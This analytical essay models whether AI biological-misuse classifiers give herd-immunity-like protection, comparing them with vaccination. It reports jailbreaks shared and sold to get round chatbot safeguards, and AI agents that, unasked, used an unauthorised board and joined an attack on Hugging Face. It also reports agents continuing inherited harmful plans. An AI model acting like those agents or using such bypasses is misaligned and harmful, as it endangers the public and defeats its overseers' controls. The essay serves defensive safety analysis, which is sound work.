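# Adoption thresholds for shared AI misuse safeguards: does the herd immunity model apply?

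## The vaccination threshold and the AI safeguards it is compared with

Herd immunity is the protection that people who aren't immune to a contagious disease get from the immunity of those around them. If a virus reaches a town where nearly everyone is immune, it soon runs out of people to infect, so a baby too young for the vaccine may never encounter it. In the standard theory, vaccination stops epidemics altogether once it covers more than a critical share of the population. That share varies by disease and is roughly 95% for measles.

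Some, but not all, companies that offer AI models run filters that block requests for help making biological weapons. If these filters worked like vaccines, persuading most companies to adopt them would be enough, and the few holdouts would matter little. Alternatively, filters might protect the public only in proportion to their use, or a single sufficiently capable unfiltered model might remove the protection they provide. Vaccination is the best understood of these cases, and its mathematics is short enough to give in full.

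### How the threshold arises

Fine, Eames and Heymann, in *Herd Immunity* (2011), note that writers use "herd immunity" loosely to mean the share of people who are immune, the critical share, or the indirect protection. The critical share follows from the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. With R0 = 4, one case leads to 4, those 4 to 16, and those 16 to 64.

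Now suppose that a share c of the population receives a vaccine. Call c the coverage. Suppose also that the vaccine fully protects a share E of those who receive it and does nothing for the others; E is the vaccine's efficacy. The immune share of the population is then cE. An infected person still has as many contacts as before, R0 of them close enough to pass on the disease, but a fraction cE of those contacts are with people who cannot catch it. That leaves

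R = R0(1 − cE)

new cases for each case. Epidemiologists call R the effective reproduction number. Above 1, each generation of cases is larger than the last and the epidemic grows; below 1, it shrinks. Setting R equal to 1 and solving for c gives the critical coverage:

c∗ = (1 − 1/R0)/E

Fine and colleagues trace this result to papers by Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975. With R0 = 4 and a perfect vaccine (E = 1), c∗ is three quarters. At that coverage, three of the four people a case would have infected are immune, so each case infects one other person and the number of cases stays level, while at higher coverage it falls.

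Efficacy also limits what coverage can achieve. If E is smaller than 1 − 1/R0, the critical coverage exceeds 100%, so R would stay above 1 even if everybody were vaccinated. Stopping a more contagious disease therefore requires a more effective vaccine as well as higher coverage.

Measles comes close to that limit. With R0 = 15, a common textbook value, and E = 0.97, the two-dose efficacy given in the CDC's *Measles Vaccine Recommendations*, c∗ is (1 − 1/15)/0.97, or about 96%. A vaccine with 93% efficacy would not be enough even if everyone received it. The 96% figure is uncertain because R0 depends on how people live and varies between populations. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage*, a study of measles elimination in Europe, assumed 95% efficacy and found that the critical coverage was 87.7% for R0 = 6 and above 99% for R0 = 19. At 97% efficacy,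 the usual public target of 95% coverage corresponds to an R0 of just under 13.

CDC figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Kindergarten MMR Coverage Fell to 92.4% in 2025-2026* (2026) show that coverage among US kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92.4% in 2025–2026. KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026) reports that more than three quarters of the states were below the 95% target. In November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization concluded that measles had re-established regular transmission in the United States, Maxmen reported in *US Has Lost Measles Elimination Status, Global Health Authorities Say* (2026). By then the country had recorded over 5,400 cases that year, more than double the 2025 total, according to CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status* (2026). The formula gives R = 1.6 at 92.4% coverage. Kindergartners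 are only one age group, so this is not an estimate of R for the whole country, but a value above 1 is consistent with the renewed transmission.

Coverage above the critical level c∗ prevents chains of infection from growing indefinitely, but cases still occur. When R is below 1, a case imported from abroad starts a chain of 1 + R + R² + ... = 1/(1 − R) cases on average. With the measles values above and 98% coverage, R is 0.74 and the average chain is about four cases long.

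### What coverage below the threshold achieves

Vaccination reduces infections even when coverage is below c∗, though the formula for c∗ alone doesn't show this. A second equation shows how large the effect is. It gives the final size of an epidemic, meaning the share of people who have caught the disease by the time the epidemic ends.

Take a perfect vaccine, and let z be the share of unvaccinated people who catch the disease. In a population of N people, (1 − c)zN of them fall ill over the whole epidemic. Each makes R0 contacts close enough for infection, scattered at random over the population, so the average person is on the receiving end of R0(1 − c)z such contacts. Since R = R0(1 − c) when the vaccine is perfect, this is simply Rz. When contacts fall at random with an average of Rz per person, the chance of receiving none at all is exp(−Rz). An unvaccinated person escapes the disease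 only by receiving none. Hence

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Ordinary algebra cannot isolate z, but a few rounds of guessing and substituting will find it. In *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021) derive the same equation as a special case of a model in which disease spreads through a network of contacts.

The table applies the equation to a disease with R0 = 3, for which the critical coverage is two thirds. For comparison, the last column gives the share of the population who would fall ill if the vaccine protected only its recipients.

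| Coverage (c) | R | Unvaccinated people who catch the disease (z) | Whole population who catch it | Whole population, without indirect protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 25% | 2.25 | 85% | 64% | 71% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 58% | 29% | 47% |
| 60% | 1.20 | 31% | 13% | 38% |
| 66.7% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 31% |

Vaccination lowers the risk to unvaccinated people even when coverage is below the threshold needed to prevent epidemics. At 50% coverage, the disease can still easily cause an epidemic, but an unvaccinated person's risk has dropped from 94% to 58%. At 60% coverage, the risk is 31%.

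The benefit also grows unevenly with coverage. The first 25 points of coverage lower an unvaccinated person's risk by only 9 points, whereas the ten points between 50% and 60% lower it by 27. A vaccination campaign that has stalled at half the population has therefore already done a good deal, and the next vaccinations would protect others the most. Someone who hopes that AI safeguards behave this way is hoping both that some level of adoption below 100% is enough and that adoption below that level still helps.

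Indirect protection follows from the model and has also been observed in mice and people. *Global control of COVID-19* describes a 1923 experiment in which Topley and Wilson exposed cages of mice to a bacterium. Mortality was 96.7% in cages with no immunized mice and about 33.3% in cages where all the mice were immunized. In cages where a third of the mice were immunized, 56.7% died. If the vaccine had protected only the mice that received it, about 76% would have died in those mixed cages. Fine and colleagues report that, after newer vaccines against pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* infections were introduced, people too old to have received them accounted for between one third and two thirds of the total fall in disease in some populations. Japan vaccinated schoolchildren against influenza for a time, and fewer old people died.

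### What the formula takes for granted

The result assumes that the harm passes from person to person, that people mix at random, and that who gets vaccinated is random. Real populations meet the last two assumptions only roughly, and epidemiologists have spent decades working out how much this matters.

Transmission from person to person is the most essential condition for herd immunity. Tetanus enters the body through contaminated wounds and does not spread between people, so a tetanus vaccine protects only the person who receives it. There is no critical level of coverage because there is no chain of infections to break. The same problem can arise with a contagious disease. Fine and colleagues point out that a vaccine that prevented illness but left people just as likely to become infected and to infect others would produce no indirect effect and no herd immunity, which is why they define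 E as effectiveness against transmission. Experts once believed, wrongly, that inactivated polio vaccine prevented paralysis without slowing the spread of the virus. Several countries have since interrupted polio transmission with that vaccine alone.

The assumption of random mixing is easier to relax. Children mostly meet other children, and some people meet far more people than average. The formula for c∗ still holds in such a population, but R0 then has to describe a typical infected person instead of an average member of the population. Because the best-connected groups spread most of the infection, R0 is higher than a simple average of contacts would suggest, which raises the critical coverage. Measuring who meets whom well enough to calculate R0 this way is often impractical.

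When vaccination is not random, the coverage needed can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Fine and colleagues give the example of a population with a high-risk group, in which each case infects five others in the group, and a low-risk group, in which each case infects one. R0 is 5, so the formula gives a threshold of 80% of the whole population. In principle, vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group would be enough, because only that group can make the number of cases grow. If that group were a tenth of the population, only 8% of the population would need to be vaccinated.

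People who refuse vaccines usually have the opposite effect. They tend to live near each other, share a school or belong to the same congregation, so an infected person among them meets many others who are unprotected. National coverage may be above c∗ while coverage in the places where the disease is circulating is far below it. Salathé and Bonhoeffer (2008), in *The effect of opinion clustering on disease outbreaks*, showed by computer simulation how such clusters can form without anyone intending them. *Model 15*, a later re-creation with published code, simulates 2,000 people, each with about ten contacts, mostly close neighbours. Every person starts with a random opinion for or against vaccination, and may then switch to the other opinion with a probability equal to the share of contacts who hold it. For each switch, the program makes another person switch in the opposite direction,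 which keeps overall coverage fixed while clusters of like-minded people form. Those in favour then become immune, one of the others catches the disease, and the program counts how many infections follow.

In the re-creation, clustering made outbreaks more likely at every level of coverage. Above about 80% coverage, the population with scattered refusal had reached herd immunity, but the population with clustered refusal still had outbreaks. Salathé and Bonhoeffer found that the effect was strongest when coverage was close to the critical value. They concluded that the coverage levels public health authorities regard as safe might be too low.

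These are simulations of stylised populations, but a simulation using real contact data gave similar results. *Assessing Vaccination Sentiments with Online Social Media* (2011) simulated influenza on a detailed record of who had come near whom, holding the vaccination rate constant and varying the clustering. When the clustering matched what the study had measured in opinions about vaccines on Twitter, an outbreak reaching more than 5% of the population could be over ten times as likely as with random vaccination.

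Hiraoka and colleagues turn the effect into a formula. They measure clustering by a number h, which is 0 when vaccinated and unvaccinated people mix freely and 1 when the two groups never meet. For a perfect vaccine the critical coverage becomes

c∗ = (1 − 1/R0)/(1 − h)

and it reaches 100% as soon as h is as large as 1/R0. Consider again the disease with R0 = 3, now with 80% coverage, comfortably above the two thirds that the simple formula requires. If mixing is random, 20% of an unvaccinated person's contacts are unvaccinated and R is 0.6. If h is 0.3, the unvaccinated make up 44% of those contacts, R among them is 1.3, and an epidemic can infect about 44% of the unvaccinated population. The critical coverage has risen to 95%. With h at a third or more, no coverage short of everyone suffices. For a disease as contagious as measles that point comes at an h of about 0.07, which is very little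 clustering indeed.

In this model, a perfect vaccine confines the epidemic to unvaccinated people, so a small cluster of them can have only a small epidemic. If the vaccine is imperfect, some vaccinated people also become infected. The outcome is then worst at an intermediate level of clustering, where unvaccinated people have enough contact with each other to sustain an epidemic and enough contact with vaccinated people to spread it to them.

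Fine and colleagues therefore advise managers of vaccination programmes to distrust target thresholds and aim for 100% coverage, knowing they will fall short but hoping to pass the true threshold, whatever it is. Another reason for caution is that the incentive to be vaccinated weakens as coverage approaches c∗, because other people's immunity already protects those who decline.

### Misuse classifiers, hosted models and open weights

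The AI safeguard in this comparison is a misuse classifier, a separate AI system that checks the requests sent to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks or flags those it classifies as dangerous. A biological-misuse classifier looks for requests and answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Where it can operate depends on how the provider (the company or group behind the model) makes the model available.

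One way is to host the model on computers that the provider controls. Users then reach it over the internet, through a website or through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. The other way is to publish the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

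In a hosted service, a classifier may score a user's request for danger before the model sees it, and a classifier may also score the answer as the model produces it. If a score passes a limit that the provider has chosen, the service can withhold the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer. In severe cases the provider may go to the police. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes this arrangement in a report on its members' safeguards. Some classifiers are general-purpose language models instructed to judge the text. Others are models trained for the task, which take more work to build but make each check faster and cheaper. A third design, the probe, is a much simpler program that reads the model's internal calculations instead of its words. All three miss some dangerous requests and flag some harmless ones, and a stricter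 setting that catches more dangerous requests also turns away more biologists with legitimate questions.

The classifier leaves the model unchanged. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls safeguards of this kind system-level because they belong to the service around the model. It distinguishes them from model-level safeguards, which developers build into the weights, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to refuse. Once someone downloads the weights and runs the model privately, requests no longer pass through the developer's computers, so the developer cannot check them. The developer can publish a classifier with the weights, and a company that hosts an open-weight model can install one, but a private user can leave it out. The developer also cannot recall the downloaded files. Model-level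 safeguards are downloaded with the weights, though the Forum warns that refusal training may be less robust in open-weight models.

Providers can share a classifier by all running the same trained system. For example, other developers can use Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, two families of classifiers for harmful content in general. Providers can also share the method. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and what is not, and another provider could use such a list, or the procedure, to train a classifier for its own service. Classifiers that read text are better suited to sharing than probes, because probes depend on the internal workings of one model and generally need retraining for each new version.

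Sharing a classifier lowers the cost of adopting it, but each provider still has to install it, pay for the extra computing, accept some delay in the answers and decide how strict to make it. Two providers using the same classifier with different settings will stop different proportions of dangerous requests.

Two of the symbols carry over to AI fairly easily. Coverage, c, becomes the fraction of access routes that have the safeguard, where an access route is a hosted service or downloadable model that can give dangerous help. Efficacy, E, becomes the block rate, the probability that the safeguard stops a dangerous request on a route that has it. A dangerous request sent to a random route would then be blocked with probability cE, just as an infected person's contact is immune with probability cE.

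R0 is harder to apply to AI safeguards. It is the number of infections that one infection causes, and it is not obvious that one provider's failure to stop a dangerous request causes failures at other providers, or that people who want dangerous help pick their provider at random. The Forum argues, without offering measurements, that the safeguards on one company's models may eventually become obsolete if other developers train models of similar ability and release them without safeguards. An unvaccinated minority does not make other people's vaccines obsolete, so if the Forum is right, the comparison with herd immunity is doubtful. The question is therefore whether a misuse classifier that only some providers use lowers the danger from the providers without it, as a vaccine lowers the risk to the unvaccinated, protects people only in proportion to its adoption, or does little for them until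 the last capable provider adopts it.

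## First question: does the harm spread between providers or move between them?

When a vaccine prevents a case of measles, it also prevents the cases that the first one would have caused. A misuse classifier doesn't have this effect, because one person's request for help with a weapon would not have led other people to make requests of their own. Refusing that person prevents at most one attempt, and on average it may prevent less than one, since the person can try another provider. If a provider refuses ten people, and eight of them try elsewhere and four of those get what they wanted, the ten refusals have prevented six successes.

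This suggests testing any safeguard by counting the harmful events that one successful block prevents in total. If the number is more than one, the harm spreads and there may be a critical level of coverage, as with measles. If it is exactly one, the safeguard protects in proportion to its use, like a tetanus vaccine. A number below one suggests displacement, in which a blocked attacker moves to another target, place, method or provider.

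Displacement also makes a provider without a classifier more dangerous as others install one, whereas an unvaccinated person becomes safer as others get vaccinated. Suppose there are ten equally capable AI providers with ten would-be attackers each, and nine of the providers install a classifier that never fails. If every attacker who is refused tries another provider until one complies, the tenth provider ends up with 100 attackers instead of ten.

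A biological attack might start an epidemic, but the R0 of the disease has no bearing on whether one request for help with an attack leads to another. These two kinds of spread are easy to confuse. The pathogen would pass from person to person, while the classifier acts much earlier, on a request for help.

Attackers can move only if there is another model they can misuse. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect some developers to release models without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. They also expect that even if some countries make safeguards compulsory, others probably won't.

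### How one provider's protection counts for everyone

A public good benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. Economists traditionally assumed that its amount is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's work. He illustrates each way of combining contributions with the defence of a city.

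In the total effort case, the city has one wall, and the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. An AI example would be fake images made to harass someone, by people who use whatever image generator is already on their phone and don't look for another. Each provider that blocks these requests removes its own share of the images.

Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's safety depends on the least protected provider, because someone determined to get help with a biological weapon needs only one capable provider to give it.

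Under the best-shot rule, the level of protection depends only on the best single effort. For example, if one company develops an excellent method for building a classifier and publishes it, the other companies' poorer methods no longer matter. Inventing a shared biological-misuse classifier is therefore a best-shot problem. Getting providers to install it is a weakest-link problem, because protection then depends on the provider with the weakest safeguards.

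*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) added another case, the weakest target, in which the attacker hits whoever has the least protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. A spammer looking to take over other people's computers behaves this way, since any computer will do and the least protected take the least effort. A gang that wants a cheap supply of scam messages might likewise settle on the AI service with the laxest checks.

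The table compares the rules for four providers. Three block 90% of dangerous requests, and the fourth blocks 10% until it improves its classifier.

| Rule | What counts | Protection at first | After the fourth provider reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Average block rate | 70% | 90% |
| Weakest link | Lowest block rate | 10% | 90% |
| Best shot | Highest block rate | 90% | 90% |
| Weakest target | Lowest block rate, for the provider attacked | 10% at the fourth provider; no attacks on the others | 90%, and any of the four may be the target |

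Biological misuse combines two of these rules. The attacker looks for the least protected provider, as in the weakest-target game, but the victims are members of the public, who may never have used any of the services. In the game, the player with the least protection suffers the loss, so everyone tries to stay slightly ahead of the lowest. Grossklags and colleagues found that, for almost all parameter values, the players together spend more on protection than is best for the group. A central planner would leave one player unprotected as a decoy and have the rest do the bare minimum. A provider whose model helps someone build a biological weapon may lose its reputation or face lawsuits, but most of the loss falls on other people, so it has less reason to stay ahead of its rivals. Leaving one capable provider unprotected as a decoy would not work either, because attackers could use its model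 to harm the public. The public is therefore only as safe as the least protected capable provider allows, as under the weakest-link rule.

Adding providers makes a weakest-link problem worse. Varian shows that if the parties have different costs, adding more of them makes a system less reliable under the weakest-link rule, where the party with the highest cost determines reliability, but more reliable under total effort, where the party with the lowest cost does. Grossklags and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from probability. If each provider independently has a 5% chance of lacking a safeguard, the chance that at least one lacks it is 23% with five providers and 64% with twenty.

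Hirshleifer showed that groups fall less far short of the ideal amount of a public good under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and further short under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who shirks also lowers their own protection. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction on groups of people and strongly confirmed it. This is reassuring only if every party cares about the outcome. In Varian's model, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the reliability of a weakest-link system, and for AI that could be a small developer that expects no blame.

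The pure weakest-link rule is also an extreme. In a correction published under the same title, Hirshleifer (1985) described a range of cases between it and total effort. These cases weight contributions by size, with smaller contributions weighing more. Equal weights give total effort, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives the weakest link. Biological misuse belongs somewhere in this range, because some people give up after a refusal, so a strong classifier at one provider prevents some misuse even if another provider has none. Car theft, hijacking and drug precursors offer evidence on how many people give up.

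### Flaws that pass from user to user

Some parts of misuse do spread. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should stop, and people who find one often share it. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced jailbreaks across online communities. They usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord and reached dedicated websites an average of 23 days later. Some users asked others not to post them publicly, so that providers would not notice. The Russian news report *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) describes criminals sharing a way around the limits of Anthropic's model Claude and selling it as a service. A jailbreak found on one provider's model can also work on another's. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a security researcher describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also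 worked on leading commercial systems.

A flaw's reproduction number is the average number of new people who successfully use it because one user passed it on. It depends on how many people each user tells per day, how likely the flaw is to work for them, and how many days pass before providers repair it. Suppose each user brings in one new successful user every two days and the flaw stays open for ten days. The reproduction number is then 5, and repairing the flaw in under two days would bring that number below 1.

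Wide coverage could do the same. If a repair stops the flaw 90% of the time wherever providers install it, the vaccination formula gives a critical coverage of (1 − 1/5)/0.9, or 89% of access routes. This calculation assumes that people forget about the flaw if it doesn't work for them. If they try it on another provider instead, the harm is displaced and 89% is too low. The calculation also assumes that people tell each other about the flaw privately, one person to the next. A single public post can reach thousands of people at once, and then only a very fast repair would help.

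Fast repair seems feasible for hosted models. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also retrained a detector every week on its own judgements of the new requests, with no further human labelling. With the detectors set to flag one harmless request in a thousand, weekly retraining cut the missed share from about 4% to 0.3%. This speed is possible because a provider can retrain a separate detector far more often than the model it guards.

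Weekly updates are frequent compared with the 23 days that jailbreaks took to reach websites. But both figures come from 2023, when hobbyists wrote most jailbreaks, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. They also warn that retraining works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. The comparison does not apply to downloaded copies of open-weight models, because a flaw in a copy can be exploited for as long as anyone uses it.

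### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

The closest parallel to infection involves AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, use software tools and often exchange messages. An agent that receives a harmful instruction may pass it to others. The reproduction number is then the average number of agents that adopt the instruction from one compromised agent.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate the reproduction number as the number of times a compromised agent hands its work on before it recovers or someone stops it, multiplied by the probability that a recipient continues the harmful course. They measured something close to that probability in 20 test scenarios. Four models caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks where they inherited a harmful plan already under way. If these rates are used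 as the probability, the reproduction number stays below one when each compromised agent makes fewer than 2.5 handoffs on average for the most resistant model, or fewer than about 1.05 for the least resistant. The experiment tested a single handoff of a plan the researchers had planted, so it did not show sustained spread or measure how often agents pass such plans on.

Wu, Ying and colleagues had in mind a July 2026 incident in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety research groups, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had asked the agents to attack, but an attacker's instructions could spread between agents the same way.

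Contagion is only one possible explanation for such a surge. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the same incident as a search for a public good. Many agents look for a method, and the more who look, the greater the chance that one finds it. Once one does, all of them can use it. The growth curve may look like that of a panic, in which each agent joins because others have, but the mechanism is different. Having fewer attackers would delay the discovery without reducing the number who could use it afterwards. A sudden rise in attacks therefore does not show that a critical coverage exists.

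*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade in simulated financial markets, models contagion as a branching process in which each compromised agent contacts a fixed number of others and each contact succeeds with a fixed probability. If harm spreads this way, whether it keeps spreading depends only on the product of those two numbers, so making agents ten times harder to compromise doesn't help if each one also reaches ten times as many others. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model tested passed the threshold for sustained spread once there were more than ten agents.

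Several teams have tried to lower the number. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, which researchers "vaccinated" by adding to their memories an invented example of safely refusing a malicious message. The share of runs without a disaster rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, and to 90.0% when the example also included warning the other agents. The agents were still as willing to accept harmless but unusual requests.

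The defence in *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needed far less coverage than a vaccination campaign would. In the simulation, 128 agents chat in random pairs, and each infected agent passes on a harmful image with some probability. The infection dies out if that probability is less than twice the rate at which agents recover. The team protected four agents, about 3% of the total, which could recognise the image and produce a harmless replacement that other agents then passed along. After 50 rounds, at most about 3% of agents were still infected, compared with 94% or more in the undefended system. Even with four protected agents, around 90% of agents were infected at some point. With 16 protected agents, the peak share infected at one time fell from nearly all agents to about 40%.

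Such a small number of protected agents could clear the infection because the cure spread too. A classifier does not spread, so each provider has to install it separately. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) also criticises spreading cures for pushing agents towards the same replacement material instead of restoring their earlier variety.

Ordinary safeguards can still produce herd immunity in a network of agents. If each compromised agent passes its work to four others and half of them adopt the harmful instruction, the reproduction number is 2. If a safeguard stops 80% of those adoptions, 63% of agents would need it to bring the reproduction number down to 1. An operator that runs most of the agents in a network could reach that level without every other operator agreeing to use the safeguard.

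### Five questions to ask about a safeguard

The answers below apply to a biological-misuse classifier. They could be the opposite for another safeguard, such as a filter on messages between agents.

1. Does stopping one harmful event prevent others? Hardly ever. A refusal affects one person's attempt. It might also discourage that person from passing on a flaw, but this is a side effect.

2. Where can the person go after a refusal, and how much harder is it there? Probably to another chatbot. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports a test in which researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. No model resisted completely, and success rates reached 88%. Obtaining an answer is still a long way from making a weapon, so the test shows that alternatives exist, not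 that they are good enough.

3. How many successes does it take to cause serious harm? Possibly one. Blocking half of all scam messages prevents roughly half the harm if the scammers do not switch, but if a single determined group needs a single source of help, the least protected capable provider matters most.

4. Who suffers if the least protected provider fails? Mostly people with no connection to it. Its managers therefore have weaker reasons to improve its safeguards than the owner of a computer that spammers might take over.

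5. Can providers repair a flaw faster than it spreads? On hosted services they may be able to, especially if they update the classifier every week. Sharing one classifier helps, because a single repair can serve every provider, but until the repair arrives a single flaw may work against all of them. Private copies of open-weight models will never receive it.

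## Working out the protection at each level of adoption

A protection curve shows the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard prevents at each level of coverage, c. For a tetanus vaccine, the curve is a straight line, while for a measles vaccine it runs above a straight line and reaches its maximum at the critical coverage, before everyone is vaccinated. The curve for a misuse classifier depends mainly on what people do after a refusal, so it differs between kinds of attacker.

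To keep the algebra short, suppose that every classifier has the same block rate, E, that attackers who choose a provider blindly are equally likely to land on any of them, and that an attempt succeeds once the attacker gets help. Many people would still fail after getting help, but if that failure rate is the same for everyone, it reduces the harm by the same proportion at every level of coverage and leaves the curve unchanged.

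### One try or several

Take first an attacker who picks a provider at random and gives up after one refusal. The share of attempts prevented is then simply the chance that a request to a random provider is blocked:

P = cE

Protection rises in a straight line with coverage. With E = 0.95, every ten points of coverage prevent another 9.5% of attempts, so the last provider to adopt contributes as much as the first. This roughly describes how people who make fake images to harass someone behave.

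An attacker who makes up to k tries fails only if all k of them fail. If the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened on the earlier ones, then

P = (cE)^k

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is generous for a shared classifier because a request that gets past it at one provider may get past it everywhere. Even so, the formula shows how quickly protection falls as attackers make more attempts. With a perfect classifier and 90% coverage, the safeguard stops 90% of attackers who try once, 73% of those who try three times and 35% of those who try ten times. Setting P to one half gives the coverage needed to halve the number of successes, which is 50% for one try, 79% for three and 93% for ten.

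For ten tries, the curve stays close to zero for most of its length. Raising coverage from zero to 50% prevents one attempt in a thousand, while raising it from 90% to 100% prevents 65% of attempts. A classifier adopted by only half the providers therefore prevents almost no misuse by people who try ten times. By comparison, vaccinating half the population against a disease with R0 = 3 prevents 69% of infections.

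Coverage and block rate enter the formula only as a product, so a perfect classifier at 90% of providers gives the same protection as one that blocks 90% of tries at all of them. If c is 0.8 and E is 0.9, adding ten points of coverage raises the product from 0.72 to 0.81, while adding ten points to the block rate raises it to 0.80. Raising the smaller of the two helps more, though the difference here is slight. The block rate also limits the protection from full adoption. At 100% coverage, P is E^k, which is only 60% for a 95% classifier and ten tries.

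The formula also allows attackers to return by chance to a provider that has already refused them, which most people would avoid. Suppose that one of ten providers lacks a classifier and the other nine have a perfect one. An attacker who picks at random each time needs ten tries on average to find the unprotected provider, whereas one who never repeats a provider needs 5.5 on average and at most ten. Avoiding repeats raises the chance of success within three tries only from 27% to 30%, but within ten tries it raises the chance from 65% to 100%. When there are only a few capable providers, (cE)^k therefore overstates the protection against anyone prepared to try most of them.

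### An attacker who weighs the cost

So far the number of tries has been fixed in advance. Someone who is after money decides how many to make. Let each try cost an amount C (capital C, to distinguish it from coverage), which includes the attacker's time and the price of an account, and let success be worth V. The attacker knows the overall coverage but cannot tell which providers have the classifier. Each try then succeeds with probability 1 − cE, and it is worth making only if

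V(1 − cE) > C

Solving for c shows that attackers give up once coverage exceeds

c∗ = (1 − C/V)/E

This is the vaccination formula with V/C, the number of tries that one prize would pay for, in place of R0. Multiplying V/C by 1 − cE gives the average number of successes from those tries, just as R0(1 − cE) gives the average number of new infections per infection. An attack stops paying when a prize no longer covers the average cost of winning the next one, much as an epidemic dies out when each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) reaches a similar stopping rule for break-ins to computer systems. In its model, the most effort a rational attacker will spend is the potential gain divided by the cost of a unit of effort, and the attacker stays away if that much effort would yield fewer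 than one successful breach on average. The paper calls the defensive spending that achieves this the "Price of Deterrence".

For V/C = 3 and E = 0.95, the critical coverage is (1 − 1/3)/0.95, or about 70%. The next table shows the critical coverage for other prizes and for a weaker classifier.

| Value of success relative to the cost of a try (V/C) | Critical coverage, E = 0.95 | Critical coverage, E = 0.80 |
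|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 63% |
| 3 | 70% | 83% |
| 5 | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | none is enough |
| 20 | 100% | none is enough |
| 100 | none is enough | none is enough |

A classifier cannot deter anyone for whom V/C exceeds 1/(1 − E), even if every provider installs it. That limit is 20 for a 95% block rate and 5 for an 80% block rate. For the same reason, a vaccine that is too weak cannot stop a very contagious disease from spreading, even if everyone is vaccinated.

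The chance to try again doesn't change the calculation as long as the attacker remains blind. The attacker learns nothing about the next provider from a refusal, so if the first try was not worth making, neither is the second. Someone who keeps going until something works makes 1/(1 − cE) tries and spends C/(1 − cE) on average, which is less than V under the same condition as before.

Protection against such an attacker stays at zero until coverage reaches a threshold, then jumps to 100%. With V/C = 3 and E = 0.95, coverage of 60% forces the attacker to make 2.3 tries on average. That costs 2.3C for a prize worth 3C, so the attacker continues and eventually succeeds. At 75% coverage the average rises to 3.5 tries, which costs more than the prize, and the attacker doesn't start. Below the threshold, the classifier reduces attackers' profits but doesn't prevent any of their successes. A government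 that watched only the number of successful attacks would see no improvement while coverage climbed from zero to 70%, and might abandon the effort just before it worked. The jump is smaller for attackers who can make only a few tries (k), because protection against them rises as (cE)^k before reaching 100% at the threshold.

Internet crime offers some support for this reasoning. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users come to no harm in a typical year, although most of them ignore most security advice. If attackers always found each person's weakest point, nearly everyone who reused a password would lose an account. They answer that a criminal who attacks millions of people at once has to cover the cost of the failures as well as the successes. In their example, a thief tries to enter bank accounts by guessing that the password is the name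 of the owner's dog. Suppose that 1% of customers choose such a password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The thief then opens about one account for every million customers attacked. The customers who use their dog's name escape because too few others do so to make the attack profitable.

Florêncio and Herley's argument describes indirect protection without contagion, and it is the strongest reason to expect herd immunity from AI safeguards. But they built it to explain a fact they already knew, so that fact cannot also be used to test it. They also left out attackers who want revenge or fame, and those who pursue one particular victim.

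Raising the cost of a try lowers the threshold. In the formula above, an attacker with V/C = 10 facing a 95% classifier gives up at 95% coverage. Doubling the cost of each try reduces V/C to 5 and the threshold to 84%. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which models a defender who invests first and an attacker who responds, also finds that costlier search favours deterrence, while a bigger prize or more productive search works against it. However, the paper finds that when protection is expensive enough, the defender's best choice is to buy only some of it, or none beyond what is already there, and accept continued attacks.

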